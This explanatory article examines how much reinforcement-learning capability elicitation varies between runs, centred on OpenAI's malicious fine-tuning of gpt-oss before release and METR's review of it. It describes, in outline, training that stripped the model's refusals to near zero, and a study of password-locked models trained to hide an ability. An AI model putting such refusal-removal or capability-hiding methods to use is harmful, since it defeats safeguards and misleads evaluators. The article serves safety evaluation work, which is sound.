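# How much reinforcement-learning capability elicitation varies from run to run, and what a single run can prove

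## What a reinforcement-learning elicitation run is and where its results vary

Capability elicitation means trying to get the best performance an AI model can give on a task, by prompting it well, giving it tools or training it further. Reinforcement learning is one form of such training. The model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour) so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. An elicitation run is one complete round of this training. Developers and outside evaluators do this before a release to find out how capable somebody else could make the model, especially where misuse could do severe harm, as with cyberattacks or biological weapons. A run often produces a single score, which readers take as a ceiling on what anyone could get the model to do. How reliable that ceiling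 is depends on how much the score would have changed if the evaluator had repeated the run or trained the model differently.

### Why evaluators train a model before judging it

Anyone who downloads or steals a model's weights can fine-tune the model, that is, train it further on examples of their own choosing. Even if the model refuses dangerous requests when it is released, fine-tuning easily removes those refusals, as Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) therefore object to testing only the released version of an open model. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, they trained it to be harmful, which they call malicious fine-tuning. The more general name is adversarial fine-tuning.

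Prompting alone can miss much of what a model can do. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) reports that GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflow vulnerabilities in CyberSecEval 2, a security benchmark. Glazunov and Brand later raised performance on that benchmark by up to twenty times with tools and step-by-step reasoning, without changing the weights. Training adds to what such methods find, and it can take little compute. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) gave a hypothetical attacker 8 hours on one H100 graphics processor, which was enough to improve an agent's results on a set of high-school hacking puzzles by more than 40% over the baseline. The attacker's options included retrying, rewriting the prompts and training the model on its own successful attempts,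 all without outside help.

### One training step

Many elicitation-style runs use an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which the DeepSeekMath paper introduced in 2024. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book about training runs and their failures, goes through a single step of it:

1. The trainer draws a batch of tasks from the training environment, which consists of the tasks, the software the model acts in and the program that scores its attempts.
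2. For each task the model makes a group of separate attempts, say eight or sixteen. One attempt is a rollout. In a hacking exercise a rollout interleaves reasoning, commands to a terminal and the terminal's replies.
3. The scoring program gives every rollout a reward, often 1 for success and 0 for failure.
4. Each rollout then gets an advantage: its reward minus the average reward of its group, divided by the group's standard deviation.
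5. An update to the weights raises the probability of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers it for the rest. The algorithm limits the size of the move, typically to about 20% of a token's old probability.
6. The trainer copies the new weights to the software that generates text, and the next batch begins.

Suppose four attempts at one task receive rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. The average and standard deviation are both 0.5, so each success gets an advantage of +1 and each failure gets −1. If all four attempts fail, every advantage is 0 and the task contributes nothing to the update. The run repeats this step hundreds of times or more and periodically saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint. At the end, the evaluator picks one checkpoint and scores it.

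Groups in which every attempt fails matter a great deal for elicitation, because the tasks of interest are often ones the model can barely do. If a model solves a task once in a hundred attempts, a group of eight attempts will contain no success 92% of the time (0.99 to the eighth power). With ten such tasks in the training set, about 45% of runs with identical settings will get through all ten without a success to reinforce, while the rest will have at least one. This example is simplified, since real training sets mix easy and hard tasks and runs return to them, but similar differences appear in practice. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), a small study of GRPO on school mathematics, 184 of the 256 entries in the first batch carried a training signal in one run, compared with 112 in a matching run.

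### Where chance enters the loop, and where the evaluator does

A run's outcome depends on its recipe and on chance. The recipe is everything the evaluator fixes before the run starts: the algorithm, hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each update), reward, environments, data, tools and run length.

| Stage | What chance decides | What the evaluator decides |
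|---|---|---|
| Start | First values of any newly added weights | Starting model, learning rate, run length |
| Drawing tasks | Order of the tasks | Which tasks, and how many |
| Rollouts | Sampled tokens, speed of tools and network, rounding | Group size, tools, time limits |
| Scoring | Time-outs and other faults in the environment | What earns a reward |
| Update | Rounding | Algorithm and its limits |
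| Final score | Sampled tokens and rounding again | Checkpoint, test tasks, attempts per task |

A seed, the number that starts the random generators, controls some of the items in the middle column, though how much it controls differs between studies. In *DAGent* (2026), which trains research agents, the seed sets the order of the data and the starting values of the adapter, a small set of extra weights that the run trains in place of the full model. But a language model writes by drawing each token at random according to its probabilities, and the usual software for generating text does not always repeat its draws even when the seed is the same.

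Timing is an easily overlooked source of variation. A command that finishes within its time limit on an idle machine may overrun on a busy one, so the attempt fails for a reason unrelated to the model. Large runs also generate rollouts while the trainer is updating the weights, so a slow rollout may come from a version of the model that is several updates old. These runs limit how old that version can be. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) found that, for coding agents, a higher limit keeps more of the sampled work. How quickly a rollout finishes can therefore affect whether the model trains on it.

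Rounding in computer arithmetic is another source of variation. Because computers round, (a + b) + c need not equal a + (b + c), so when a graphics processor adds a long column of numbers in pieces, a different order can give a slightly different sum. The difference usually has no effect, but when two candidate tokens are almost tied, it can change which one is chosen, and the text may diverge from there, as *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) explains. Parallel hardware, the common explanation, does not fully account for this variation. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows that the same matrix multiplication on the same data, repeated a thousand times on a graphics processor, gives results that are identical to the last bit.

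When a request is repeated, the main difference is which other requests the server processes with it. A server handles requests in batches whose size depends on traffic, and the batch size alters how the processor splits its sums, which can change the model's output. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes this effect in SGLang, a widely used program for running language models. It occurs even at temperature 0, the setting at which the model always takes its most probable token. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), accuracy on a mathematics competition varied by up to 9% across twelve hardware and batch configurations. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that higher numerical precision reduces the problem considerably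 but uses more memory and is slower.

A swapped token can spoil one answer in a test, but in training it can also affect later rollouts. A different rollout may earn a different reward, which shifts the group's average and therefore the advantage of every other rollout in the group. This changes the weight update, and the updated model generates the next batch.

Engineers can remove this source of variation. The SGLang team and the developers of slime, a training framework, got two independent runs on an 8-billion-parameter model to produce identical curves. They had to replace several numerical routines, seed the random draws and fix a list of settings in the training software, and text generation became about a third slower on average. This reproducibility is valuable to an auditor checking that a run took place as described, but it does little to show how typical the run was. The two identical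 curves count as only one sample from the distribution, and a different seed would still give a different curve.

The right-hand column of the table can matter as much as the middle one. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, a run at one learning rate peaked at step 30 and then lost 10 percentage points, while a run at a tenth of that rate was still improving when it stopped at step 80. An evaluator who had tried only one of these settings could not have told from the final score that the setting was at fault.

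### Training-run noise, evaluation noise and recipe sensitivity

Three quantities describe how results vary. Evaluation noise is the difference in measured score when the evaluator scores the same checkpoint again. Training-run noise is the difference in true performance between checkpoints from replicate runs, which share a recipe and differ in their seed. Recipe sensitivity is the difference that a change of recipe makes. Some invented figures show how they sit together. An evaluator trains a model with recipe A and with recipe B, three seeds each, and scores every final checkpoint twice:

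| Run | First scoring (%) | Second scoring (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, seed 1 | 42 | 46 | 44 |
| A, seed 2 | 53 | 49 | 51 |
| A, seed 3 | 36 | 38 | 37 |
| B, seed 1 | 57 | 55 | 56 |
| B, seed 2 | 47 | 51 | 49 |
| B, seed 3 | 62 | 58 | 60 |

Differences along a row are evaluation noise, here 2 to 4 points. Within recipe A, the spread down the last column, from 37 to 51, is mostly training-run noise. Recipe A averages 44 and recipe B averages 55, so the estimated recipe sensitivity is 11 points. With only one run per recipe, the evaluator could easily have ranked the recipes the wrong way round, because A beats B on seed 2.

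For a fixed recipe the two kinds of noise add up as variances. If σ_T is the standard deviation of training-run noise and σ_E that of evaluation noise, and the evaluator scores one checkpoint m times and takes the average, then

variance of the reported score = σ_T² + σ_E² / m.

In the figures for recipe A, the test variance σ_E² is about 6 and the training variance σ_T² is about 46. One run scored once therefore has a standard deviation of √52, or 7.2 points. Rescoring that checkpoint indefinitely would reduce this only to √46, or 6.8 points, because most of the variation arose in training. Error bars from the test alone would be about 2.4 points in this example, roughly a third of the true uncertainty about what the recipe produces.

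To separate the two kinds of noise, *WinDOM* (2026), a study of models that operate graphical interfaces, started three GRPO runs from a byte-identical checkpoint and tested them at temperature 0, so as to attribute any remaining spread to training. This works fully only if batch sizes and hardware also stay the same. Verma warns against using the variation between neighbouring checkpoints of one run to measure training-run noise, because those checkpoints share a history and their variation does not show how a run with a different seed would have turned out.

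An evaluator cannot be very confident in applying another study's estimate of the variation between seeds, because published spreads range from under one percentage point in *WinDOM* to a standard deviation of 12 points on one measure in *Never Stop Thinking* (2026). In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the variation between seeds of one fine-tuning recipe was larger than the effect of any change to data or recipe that the study tried.

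### What a high score proves and a low score leaves open

If a run produces a checkpoint that scores 60% on held-out tasks, meaning tasks that weren't used in training or in choosing the recipe and checkpoint, then the model can be trained to score about 60%. Evaluation noise makes the exact figure uncertain, and the finding is valid only if the answers aren't available online and the scoring program doesn't reward tricks. The finding holds even if the run was unusually lucky, because the checkpoint is a file that works on any suitable machine.

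A score of 20% is weaker evidence, because it shows only that this run, with this recipe and this seed, stopped at 20%. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* argues that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds on capability, because there is no principled way to tell whether anyone has elicited a capability optimally. According to *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), which sets out how a developer might argue that a model cannot do serious harm in cyberspace, fine-tuning may fail because the example solutions suit the model badly or because the training does not converge. Reinforcement learning can also fail because it can reinforce only what the model happens to try.

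A low score is stronger evidence that a model lacks an ability when the run would probably have produced a high score if the model were capable of one. That probability is hard to know for a real model. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) studied models that were known to have a hidden ability. They were trained to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. The study then tried to recover the ability without the password. A few good demonstrations were often enough. When only poor demonstrations were available, simple reinforcement learning still recovered most of the performance, provided the demonstrations were good enough to start from. A failed run is therefore some evidence of inability, and stronger evidence if the model already succeeds occasionally. The result carries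 over imperfectly, because an ability hidden by training may be easier to recover than one that training would have to build.

A capability ceiling is the highest score that anyone could get from a model within a stated budget and set of methods. Every valid run within those limits gives a lower bound on the ceiling. The average run understates it, because a misuser who can pay for several runs keeps the best one. In the invented figures above, someone who can pay for three runs of recipe A gets a model that scores about 51%, although the recipe averages 44%, and someone who tries both recipes gets 60%. Evaluations cannot establish an upper bound when budget and methods are unlimited, but within stated limits the ceiling can be estimated, and repeated runs can support or undermine that estimate.

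How much elicitation to do is a matter of judgement. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* defines elicitation by the amount of enhancement that "a motivated bad actor would carry out", but adds that some way of improving a model's score will always remain, so "there is no clear boundary about how much elicitation should be done". It describes a conservative rule of putting in more effort than any likely attacker as probably too conservative to be a good use of safety work. It leaves the right amount as an open question, and practice varies. Wei and colleagues used 8 processor-hours, while Wallace and colleagues assumed an adversary with a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. One developer's framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), ties elicitation to the resources of the actors in each threat model but does not specify how much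 computing power to use for fine-tuning.

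## The test OpenAI ran on gpt-oss before release, and what its error bars cover

In August 2025 OpenAI released the weights of two reasoning models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, for anyone to download. Because it could not revoke access afterwards, it had first put the larger model through malicious fine-tuning. Eric Wallace said the aim was to "estimate a rough 'upper bound' on the possible harms from adversaries", Infosecurity Magazine reported. Wallace and colleagues describe the training only in outline, to avoid instructing attackers. The case is still unusually well documented, because OpenAI also published a model card, and METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities, published a review of the method.

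### The attacker and the yardstick

OpenAI imagined an attacker who knows machine learning, has strong infrastructure for reinforcement learning, can collect specialist data and can spend a seven-figure dollar sum on computing. This attacker cannot build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but can train gpt-oss considerably further. OpenAI simulated the attacker using the training software behind its own reasoning models, and kept gpt-oss at its highest reasoning setting throughout. Wallace and colleagues did not expect a dramatic change in general ability, because gpt-oss had already gone through extensive reinforcement learning. They looked for gains in biology and cybersecurity, two of the three areas that OpenAI tracks under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. They left out the third, AI self-improvement, because they judged the model far from dangerous there.

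In biology, a model reaches the framework's High level by giving novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, towards creating a known biological threat. OpenAI had already judged o3, one of its closed models, to be below High in both areas, so if gpt-oss still scored below o3 after the extra training, it was presumably below High too.

OpenAI started from a near-final checkpoint of gpt-oss-120b and added a stage of reinforcement learning to remove refusals, rewarding the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and after "mild hyperparameter tuning" the model kept its general ability on benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of hard science questions. OpenAI then made two further efforts, one aimed at biology and the other at cyberattacks.

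### Biology

In the biology run, OpenAI trained the model to alternate between reasoning and searching the web. The training data combined public biology datasets, in-house questions on laboratory know-how and organic chemistry, browsing tasks from an earlier OpenAI research agent, and the anti-refusal data. Early experiments had shown that the model was furthest behind human experts at debugging laboratory protocols, so OpenAI built a dataset for that skill. It used o3 to insert errors into protocols from the internet, then trained gpt-oss to find them.

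Four tests measured the outcome. ProtocolQA consists of questions about what went wrong in a published laboratory procedure. TroubleshootingBench has the same kind of question about 52 procedures that are not online, which scientists wrote down from their own work. Gryphon Free Response has long-form questions on the stages of creating a biological threat, and Tacit Knowledge is a multiple-choice test of things specialists know but rarely publish. The scores in this table are approximate.

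| Test | gpt-oss before (%) | gpt-oss after (%) | o3 (%) | Expert baseline (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA | 26 | 28 | 39 | 54 |
| TroubleshootingBench | 23 | 26 | 32 | 36 |
| Gryphon Free Response | 0 | 72 | 72 | 20 |
| Tacit Knowledge | 68 | 76 | 77 | 80 |

The large gain on Gryphon Free Response came mostly from the model no longer refusing, since the released model scored zero by declining to answer. Refusals were not a substantial problem on the other three tests. Scores on the two troubleshooting tests rose by only two or three points, which on TroubleshootingBench is one or two questions out of 52. The training therefore did little to improve troubleshooting, the skill OpenAI had targeted with its synthetic protocols.

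It is unclear whether the trained model or o3 scored higher on Tacit Knowledge. Wallace and colleagues write that the trained model beat o3 by one point, but their chart appears to show o3 about a point ahead. In OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), o3 also scores highest. The card covers the release version of gpt-oss and the paper covers a near-final checkpoint, so their numbers are not strictly comparable. A one-point difference is also too small to rank two models.

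SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests. On average, the trained model scored about the same as o3, and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528, a rival open-weight model, with web access. OpenAI also had several copies of the model answer each question and took the most common answer, but this did not improve the results.

OpenAI considered whether gpt-oss would add to what attackers could already download. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open-weight model scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison underestimates what an attacker could get from the existing models, because OpenAI did not give them the same malicious training or tools.

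### Cybersecurity

The cyber run used capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which the solver breaks into a piece of software or deciphers data to recover a hidden string. OpenAI divided its material into separate sets:

- 264 challenges at high-school, college and uncategorised level served for training. They covered cryptography, reverse engineering, web attacks and several other skills.
- Cybench, a public benchmark, served for early stopping, which means halting a run when the score on a separate set of tasks stops improving. OpenAI first dropped the few Cybench challenges that overlapped with its other sets.
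- Professional-level challenges served only for the final test.

If OpenAI had used the professional challenges to decide when to stop, it would have picked a moment when the model happened to do well on them, and the final score would have been too high.

The model worked in a Linux terminal with standard attack tools and could browse the web. Solutions to many public challenges are online, so OpenAI had o3 list the websites that carried them and blocked those sites. OpenAI also blocked any page containing the answer string or, in most cases, the challenge's name. OpenAI saw no cheating through the browser.

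The trained model did slightly better than the original on the professional challenges, but the gain was within the confidence intervals. OpenAI puts the trained model 3 percentage points below o3 on these challenges. On five cyber ranges, simulated networks where an attacker has to chain several steps, every model scored 0% without help. Wallace and colleagues imply that models had some success with hints, but the model card states that no model solved any scenario even then.

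Wallace and colleagues suggest that the gain was small because the biology model had improved mostly by no longer refusing and by being able to browse, and neither change helped on the cyber tests. The original gpt-oss never refused on those tests. Even after training with a browser, the model did not try to browse in 74% of cases, and browsing turned up something useful only 4% of the time. Its failures came mostly from weak general agentic skills. It misjudged time limits, waited on slow commands, dropped promising approaches and guessed at the answer. The model had already been trained at length on such skills, so a few hundred hacking challenges might not add much.

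OpenAI also tried methods other than reinforcement learning. It trained gpt-oss on successful solutions from a precursor of o3, and in a variant had gpt-oss reword those solutions first. It let the model propose several next steps and choose the best, and it allowed repeated attempts. None of these added more than four percentage points. To estimate what many more attempts would achieve, Wallace and colleagues fitted the curve

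pass@k = 100 · (1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)),

where pass@k is the percentage of challenges solved at least once in k attempts, p is the chance that one attempt succeeds, and α allows for the fact that repeated attempts tend to fail in the same way. On this curve the model would need 367 attempts to reach 75% on the professional challenges. An attacker searching open-source code for weaknesses in private could afford that many, but an attacker trying to stay hidden on a live system probably could not.

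A flat result may reflect the model's limit or a failed run. The trained model's score on its training challenges would help distinguish the two, because a successful run should at least have raised that score. Wallace and colleagues leave those scores out of their published charts for the sound reason that a score on training tasks does not measure capability. They also plot the model's progress during the biology run but not during the cyber run. However, a different kind of training, on solutions from an o3 precursor, did not help either, which suggests that the model was near its limit.

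### How the intervals were made

The cyber tests score a model by pass@12, so a challenge counts as solved if at least one of twelve attempts succeeds. OpenAI ran 16 attempts at each capture-the-flag challenge and estimated pass@12 from them. For the error bars, Wallace and colleagues used a form of bootstrapping, a method that treats the recorded data as a stand-in for fresh data:

1. For each challenge, draw attempts at random from those on record, returning each to the pool after drawing it, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
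2. Calculate pass@12 from this new set.
3. Repeat many times, and take the values at the 5th and 95th percentiles as the ends of the interval.

The interval between those percentiles contains 90% of the results, not the 95% stated in the caption. If the results follow a bell curve, a true 95% interval would be about 19% wider, which would make the small cyber gain look even weaker.

The method also understates uncertainty on challenges the model never solved. If the model failed all 16 attempts, every redrawn set contains only failures, and the challenge contributes zero each time. The interval then doesn't account for the possibility that a seventeenth attempt would have succeeded. If the model succeeded once in 16 attempts, and each redrawn set also has 16, the success is missing from about 36% of the sets (15/16 to the sixteenth power), which pulls the lower end of the interval down. Wallace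 and colleagues warn that the procedure can produce lopsided intervals. The problem matters most on hard challenges, where a model may succeed only once in many attempts.

This calculation varies only the attempts and keeps the challenges fixed, so the cyber intervals measure only evaluation noise. They do not show how the model would perform on a different set of professional challenges. For biology, Wallace and colleagues report bootstrapped 95% intervals but do not specify whether they resampled questions, answers or both. Resampling questions would also account for chance in which questions the test includes.

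Either way, all the data came from one trained checkpoint, so the intervals leave out training-run noise (σ_T² in the previous section's formula). Wallace and colleagues' finding that the cyber gain is within the intervals therefore means that the gain could disappear if they tested the same checkpoint again. Repeating the training might have produced a larger gain or none.

How much this omission matters depends on the claim. The claim that the trained model is weaker than o3 at professional challenges rests on a 3-point gap. If replicate runs of the cyber recipe had a standard deviation of 3 points, a modest figure invented for illustration, the difference between two runs would have a standard deviation of about 4.2 points. A second run would then have roughly a one-in-four chance of scoring at least 3 points higher than the first, enough to match o3. This calculation ignores noise in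 the tests themselves.

The claim that gpt-oss stayed below High is better supported. On ProtocolQA, the trained model scored about 26 points below the expert baseline and about 14 below the median expert, who scored 42%. On TroubleshootingBench, it scored about 11 points below the experts' 80th percentile. With the same 3-point spread between runs, a second run would close that 11-point gap less than 1% of the time, but with a 12-point spread, the largest between seeds mentioned in the previous section, it quite possibly could. On the cyber ranges, the model had no successes. These wide margins make an unlucky seed a less likely explanation for the low scores, but they do less to rule out a poor training recipe, which would teach the model little with any seed.

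### One run, as far as the record goes

The preprint and its appendices don't report a repeated training run or mention seeds. Wallace and colleagues write of "an incremental RL run" for biology and describe the cyber training in similar terms. They mention tuning only for the anti-refusal stage, where they call it "mild" and don't list the settings they tried. OpenAI adds in the model card that the team consulted internal researchers on the best hyperparameters "and changed when necessary". This suggests that experienced people checked the recipe, but outsiders can't tell from it how sensitive the result was to changes in the recipe.

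OpenAI may have done more than it published. Before the gpt-oss experiments, it had applied malicious fine-tuning to o4-mini, one of its closed models, and shown reviewers the preliminary results. This was useful practice with the method but not a replicate run, because the starting model was different.

Wallace and colleagues list several reasons why they may not have reached the model's maximum capability. Their training sets were fairly small and had gaps. For example, they included many cryptography challenges but no real, previously unknown software vulnerabilities. The tools around the model were basic, and other research has shown that more elaborate setups, in which agents delegate tasks and track their progress, can raise performance. More pre-training might also have helped in areas that depend on knowledge, for instance by restoring the documents on dangerous subjects that OpenAI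 had filtered out. They also mention random noise, with confidence intervals several points wide, especially on the cyber tests. They do not list variation between training runs as a limitation.

The model card is inconsistent about whether its results are upper or lower bounds. For biology, OpenAI describes conditions designed to test "the upper-bound capabilities of the model". For capture-the-flag challenges, it says the results "likely represent lower bounds on model capability", because better tools or elicitation could raise them substantially. The second description fits both areas better, since a valid run shows only that the model's maximum capability is at least as high as its score.

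### METR's review

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to critique the method before it settled the final experiments, and gave them an early draft of the paper and details of the training data. METR also read transcripts from the tests on o4-mini. Its nondisclosure agreement required OpenAI's approval before it could publish its review. METR reports that the approval process did not change its conclusions, but that at OpenAI's request METR removed a reference to differences between the draft and the final paper.

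The scope was narrow. OpenAI asked for recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days using obtainable data, and METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights. METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as highly urgent. By its own count OpenAI carried them out as follows:

| Category | Made | Carried out | Urgent, made | Urgent, carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
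| Elicitation | 7 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Additional evaluations | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Mitigations | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Other information | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 17 | 8 | 6 | 5 |

Several of the urgent items concerned ProtocolQA because it was the only one of OpenAI's four biology evaluations on which o3 had not already passed the expert baseline. METR asked for checks on the test's robustness and for training data closer to its questions. OpenAI fixed an earlier version of the test that had overestimated performance, reran all the models on the new version, and added the synthetic protocols with inserted errors. It also wrote out its assumptions about the attacker, separated refusals from real failures, and plotted how scores changed with more attempts.

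The sixth urgent item remains in dispute. METR asked for clear criteria for classifying a model as High, and OpenAI answered that it uses a holistic process that also considers threat models and safeguards. When METR raised the matter again after publication, OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry. It did not share the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or how it had registered them. METR suggested that a developer could at least give its thresholds to the public or to outside reviewers before running the evaluations that use them.

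This disagreement also affects how much a single run can prove. An outsider who knows the threshold can judge whether another seed could have crossed it by comparing the model's distance from the threshold with a plausible spread between runs. OpenAI gives the experts' 80th percentile as an indicative threshold on TroubleshootingBench, but it has not published how it combines the tests into a decision. The margins calculated above therefore measure distance from expert scores, which may not be the distance that mattered to OpenAI.

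METR notes that OpenAI reported adopting nine of its 17 recommendations, but METR's table adds up to eight. The most likely explanation for the difference is the request for clear criteria. METR classed it as only partly addressed and left it out of the count, while OpenAI's list of implemented recommendations includes a clarification of its criteria.

OpenAI counts 22 recommendations from all the reviewers, of which it acted on 11, including nine of the 12 marked highly urgent. Subtracting METR's 17 leaves five from SecureBio and Kang, two of which OpenAI adopted. But METR marked only six of its own as highly urgent, so the other six would have to come from SecureBio and Kang, who made only five in total. OpenAI may have grouped the recommendations or graded their urgency differently, but neither document explains the mismatch.

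Neither METR nor OpenAI has publicly described a recommendation to repeat the training. METR explains its six urgent recommendations, and the model card's appendix describes ten that OpenAI adopted and three that it declined. The closest was to check whether fine-tuning performed as well as it could, and OpenAI responded by consulting colleagues about hyperparameters. By the card's count, nine of the 22 recommendations remain undescribed, so a reviewer may have asked for repeat runs in one of those. The 14-day limit could also have discouraged the request, depending on how long a run took. The reviewers could look for weaknesses in the training recipe by examining the method, but that would not measure how much its results vary.

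Wallace and colleagues presented the study at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, and hoped it would guide the testing of future open-weight models. OpenAI's closed models improved from 27% on capture-the-flag evaluations with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*. The company warned that upcoming models might reach High. If open-weight models improve in the same way, their scores will come closer to the thresholds, and a spread between runs that made little difference to the verdict on gpt-oss could change the verdict on a later model.

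## Setting hyperparameters, run length and the checkpoint to score

An evaluator who trains a model with reinforcement learning has to choose an algorithm, its hyperparameters, the length of training and the checkpoint to score. A poor choice can hide most of what a model could learn. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to play text adventures. PPO, the older algorithm from which GRPO descends, raised the model's success rate from 15% to 88%. GRPO raised it only to 18%, so an evaluator who had tried only GRPO would have reported that reinforcement learning adds three percentage points.

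### What each setting does

| Setting | What it controls | How a bad value shows in the training record |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | Size of each update to the weights | Too high: reward peaks early, then falls. Too low: reward is still climbing when the run ends |
| Batch size | Number of rollouts behind each update | Too small: a fast start, then scores on other benchmarks stall |
| Rollouts per task | Size of the group that sets the average reward | Too few: most groups have identical rewards and teach nothing |
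| Clipping range | How far one update can move a token's probability | Too wide: sudden collapse. Too narrow: reward hardly moves |
| Drift penalty | Pull back towards the starting model | Too weak: malformed commands or repetitive text. Too strong: reward stays near its starting level |
| Permitted staleness | How many updates old a rollout may be | Too high: erratic reward, as the model moves away from the version that wrote the rollouts |

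No learning rate suits every run. For models with 8 billion parameters, *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) used 5 × 10⁻⁷ for mathematics, while *Data Recipes for Agentic Models* (Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) used 5 × 10⁻⁶, ten times as much, for a coding agent. PPO needs two learning rates, one for the model and one for the critic, a second network that predicts an attempt's reward. On multi-turn tasks, *Turn-PPO* (2025) found that the critic's rate had to be about 5 to 10 times the model's, or training could stagnate or diverge.

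Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report some of the clearest effect sizes for agents in *ARLArena*. They added stabilising measures to GRPO one at a time on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. Training the model first on its own best attempts raised the success rate by 20.7 percentage points, a penalty for malformed output added 7.3, and a drift penalty added another 18.1. They also varied the clipping range of GSPO, a relative of GRPO that clips whole responses instead of single tokens. Tightening the range by one step added 3.4 points, and tightening it by another step took away 9.9. These figures have no error bars, so the 3.4-point gain could be noise, but gains of around 20 points are unlikely to be.

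Whether to use the drift penalty in elicitation is a difficult choice, because the penalty restrains the change that the evaluator is trying to produce. Khatri and colleagues left it out and kept a run stable for 100,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor working for one hour), but when Raoof and colleagues left it out, their run collapsed. Whether a model needs the penalty seems to depend on the rest of the training recipe.

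Khatri and colleagues tried groups of 8, 16, 24 and 32 rollouts per task while keeping the total number of rollouts fixed, and the results hardly changed. A likely reason is that group size doesn't affect the expected number of successes. If a model solves a kind of task once in a hundred attempts, 768 rollouts on such tasks contain about eight successes on average, whether they are split into 96 groups of 8 or 24 groups of 32. To get more successes into each update, the evaluator has to enlarge the whole batch or choose easier tasks.

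Khatri and colleagues found that staleness limits of four and eight updates worked equally well on mathematics. Raoof and colleagues allowed sixteen, which could have contributed to the collapse of their run, but they did not test this.

### When the sampling and training software disagree

Rounding also creates a mismatch between the program that generates rollouts and the one that computes updates. Both use the same weights but round differently, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. The update depends on the ratio of these probabilities. If the sampling program gave a token a probability of 0.10 and the training program gives it 0.12, the ratio is 1.2, which is already at the edge of a 20% clipping range before the model has learned anything. Most discrepancies are far smaller, but a long rollout contains thousands of tokens. According to *FP8-RL* (2026), the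 trainer in effect learns from a different model's rollouts, which can make a run unstable or collapse it.

The effect can be large. When Khatri and colleagues switched the model's final layer, where the discrepancy is worst, to 32-bit arithmetic in both programs, the pass rate at which training levelled off rose from 0.52 to 0.61. With a better overall recipe, the same fix made little difference to their 8-billion-parameter model but still helped a larger one.

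Researchers disagree about the root cause. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) attributes the mismatch to BF16, the usual 16-bit number format, which covers a wide range of values but rounds coarsely. FP16 also uses 16 bits but rounds eight times more finely, and the paper reports that switching to it almost eliminates the mismatch. *Beyond Precision* (2026) reports much the same collapse with FP16 as with BF16. Lowering the learning rate on a schedule triggered by response length stabilised its runs in both formats. The two findings are compatible if rounding starts the instability in some runs and oversized updates amplify it in others. FP16 is easy to try, but an evaluator can't assume that it will keep a run stable.

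*FP8-RL* lists several other remedies that leave the number format unchanged, including reweighting each token by the capped ratio of the two probabilities and making the two programs agree to the last bit. All of these remedies are part of the recipe, because two evaluators who use the same learning rate and batch size but different sampling software may get different results for reasons neither has recorded.

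### Why a longer run is not always a safer test

Training a model for longer can make it worse instead of bringing it closer to its ceiling. *Beyond Monolithic Architectures* (2026) reports ten runs of Search-R1, a method for training models to use a search engine. One run had collapsed by step 200, seven by step 500 and nine by step 1,000, meaning that their scores fell to nearly zero and stayed there. None of the ten runs of the paper's own method collapsed. Because the paper promotes that method, Search-R1 may have been tuned less carefully, so the exact rates deserve some caution. Still, an evaluator using these Search-R1 settings would probably have got a working model at step 200 and a useless one at step 1,000.

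There is no agreed explanation for collapse. *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (2026) collects several proposals for search agents:

- Successful and failed attempts often share most of their tool calls, so an update that discourages the failures also discourages correct steps.
- The model's output shrinks to a fixed template that ignores the question.
- Positive and negative advantages fall out of balance when every step of an attempt gets the same credit.

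Wang and colleagues add another cause, overly permissive clipping, and found that clipping whole responses, as GSPO does, gave steady improvement. But in Khatri and colleagues' mathematics experiments, several GSPO runs diverged partway through. Restarting from an earlier checkpoint fixed this for their 8-billion-parameter model but not for the larger one. A setting that keeps one experiment stable may not work in another, so the evaluator has to monitor each run.

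One warning sign is a high share of rollouts that hit the length limit before the model has finished. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments with a batch of 768 rollouts, a share of 10–15% typically led to a decline that did not reverse without intervention. Their most stable recipe kept the share below 5% for more than 90% of training.

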